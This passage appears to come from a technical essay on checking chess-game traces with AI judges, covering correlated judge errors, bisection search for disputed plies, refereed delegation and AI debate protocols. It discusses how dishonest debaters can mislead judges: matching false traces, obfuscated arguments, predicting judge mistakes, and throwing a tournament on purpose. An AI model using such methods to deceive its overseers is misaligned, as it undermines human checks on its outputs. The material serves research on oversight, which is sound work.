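This shrinks steadily as the panel grows if there is no correlation, but stays the same as for a single judge if the correlation is 1. A panel of K judges does as well as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges.

In practice this number is small. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.39 for that result. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best single judge.

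A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

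Researchers disagree about whether it helps to choose judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same one, and that mixing frontier and open-weight models gave the most independent information. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, TypeSafe's one-pass model.

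The overlap between the writer's mistakes and the judge's is likely to be worst when one model both writes and judges the trace. Suppose a model applies the false rule that White regains a castling right when the rook returns to h1. It will write the false transition and then approve it, and any number of copies voting on it will do the same. The judge's average miss rate is a poor guide here, because the writer makes the same mistakes that the judge is worst at catching.

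*Hard2Verify* offers some evidence of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find. When gpt-oss-20B reasoned only briefly, taking the majority of up to 16 of its answers barely changed its score for judging steps, while longer reasoning raised the score from 59.7 to 70.9.

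### Finding a disagreement by halving

Suppose two parties submit traces of an 80-ply game that have the same starting position and moves but different final positions. A judge can decide between them by checking one move.

The judge first asks both parties for the position after ply 40. If their answers agree, the judge continues with the second half of the game, and otherwise with the first half. Each question roughly halves the stretch in dispute, from 80 plies to 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. After these seven rounds, the parties agree on the position before some ply and disagree on the position after it. The judge makes that move and sees which party is wrong. A party that considers a move illegal answers "illegal" for that ply and every later one.

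For the castling game, the judge would ask about plies 5, 8 and 9 and then check g1h1.

In an 80-ply game, the judge reads 14 positions, or about 840 characters, instead of two traces totalling 10,800 characters. If one party is honest, it always wins. The position at the start of the final ply is true because the honest party agreed to it, and the honest party's next position is also true. The other party's answers in earlier rounds don't affect the result.

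If two traces differ, agree again and then differ once more, halving may find a later disagreement instead of the first. The judge can use any ply with an agreed position before it and a disputed one after it. Both parties must use the same convention for the en passant field, or the search may find only a difference in notation.

*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) developed this kind of search into a general method. A client with a weak computer gives the same program to several servers. If their answers differ, the client looks for a step at which two servers start from the same state and reach different ones, and carries out that step itself. A state can include all of a computer's memory, so the servers send short fingerprints of their states, called hashes. The method relies on nobody being able to find two states with the same hash.

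Their theorem covers every efficiently computable function. As long as at least one server is honest, the client gets the correct answer, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. They also built Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and tested it on commercial cloud servers.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. A referee finds the first training step on which two companies' results differ, then the first operation that differs within that step, and repeats only that operation. Computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results, a problem similar to differences in notation, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same. They also dropped the halving, because sending fewer than 100 hashes at once is quicker than several rounds of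 questions. Sending all the hashes at once would also be quicker for an 80-ply chess game.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In a debate, one AI model defends a claim, another attacks it, and a judge with much less time decides. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a debate protocol doubly efficient if it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need far less computation and should consult human judgement only a few times.

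Their first protocol also uses halving. The defender states the position in the middle of the computation, and the attacker chooses the half it claims contains a mistake. They repeat this until one step is left, which the judge checks. For a computation with T steps and S bits of memory, the theorem bounds the honest debater's time by a multiple of T log T and the judge's by a multiple of S log T. The number of questions about human judgement stays constant, however long the computation is.

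The second protocol is closer to a chess trace. The defender writes out the whole computation, the attacker names one supposed error, and the judge checks only that place. The judge's time no longer depends on the amount of memory. However, the judge and the debaters must be able to question separate copies of each debater that do not communicate, so that a debater cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions.

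For a game, the defender supplies the trace and the attacker names a ply. The judge needs seven bits to identify one of 80 plies, then reads two positions and a move. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reading further by having the defender write down the value of every gate in a circuit. The judge then reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

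A debate also changes the effect of an unreliable judge. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate per ply rejects 55% of correct traces if it checks every ply, but only 1% if it checks a single ply that an attacker names at random. An attacker that can predict the judge's mistakes raises the rate back to 55%, because it will name a ply that the judge would misjudge whenever the trace contains one.

The 2023 paper's theorem for judges whose answers vary at random doesn't help here, because the number of questions grows with K², where K measures how strongly the final result depends on small changes in the probabilities of individual answers. If a game is legal only when all 80 plies pass, K is about 80 and K² is about 6,400, far more than the 80 checks the judge was trying to avoid. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with a judge that is consistently wrong about some questions.

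### If neither party is honest

All these guarantees fail if no party is honest. If two writers make the same mistake, their traces match, no dispute arises, and the judge accepts an illegal game without checking any moves. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to make the same mistake.

Two different false traces can also mislead the judge. If one has a fault at ply 20 and the other at ply 50, the search can end at ply 20, and the party with the later fault wins. The judge learns only that the loser's trace is false. Arun and colleagues state the same limit for their protocol. If all the companies are dishonest, the protocol exposes all but one and accepts that one's false result.

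Having more parties makes it more likely that one of them is honest, but also creates new ways to cheat. In a knockout tournament, a dishonest party could claim the true result and then lose on purpose. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) prevents this by making each party commit to a hash of its entire computation before the search begins. The work an honest party must do to defend its result then grows only with the logarithm of the number of dishonest opponents.

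Another approach is to give the parties an incentive to be honest. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) replaces the honest party with two rational parties, each maximising its own payoff. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), a commercial application already uses one of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum's protocols to give competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

In AI debate, training is supposed to supply this incentive by rewarding the attacker for exposing a false claim. Chen, Kalai and Xi question whether developers can rely on it. They note that debate requires two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and depends on lies being harder to construct than to refute.

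Refuting a lie can be very hard if the defender doesn't write out the whole argument. A dishonest defender can split an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest attacker can't tell which one is false, even if it knows that one must be. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. The 2023 protocols avoid it by requiring the full argument in writing. A chess trace is also written out in full, so an attacker needs only 80 short checks to find any fault.

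For arguments too long to write out, the attacker in the 2025 protocol estimates how likely each part is to be true, and the defender must then show that an estimate is wrong. An honest attacker can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, but only on average over many questions.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens this result. In its protocol, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. The attacker may either challenge one part of an argument or object that the whole argument depends too heavily on single parts. Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when at most half do. Then the defender has misreported at least a quarter of the papers it counts as support, so an attacker who checks a random paper from that group has at least a 25% chance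 of finding a lie. If the defender claims support from only 50 of 99 papers, one error could reverse the result, and the attacker can win by pointing this out.

By this measure, a claim that a game is legal is as fragile as possible, because it depends on all 80 plies. An attacker that could not recognise the false transition would have a 1 in 80 chance of picking it, the same as a grader that checks a single ply. Li and colleagues also prove that, if debaters can only consult human judgement as a black box, no protocol can do fundamentally better than theirs. For a legality claim split into single plies, the number of questions is therefore proportional to the number of plies. In chess, the attacker can apply the rules to every ply itself. A grader with time for 80 checks can do the same, and then needs no honest party.
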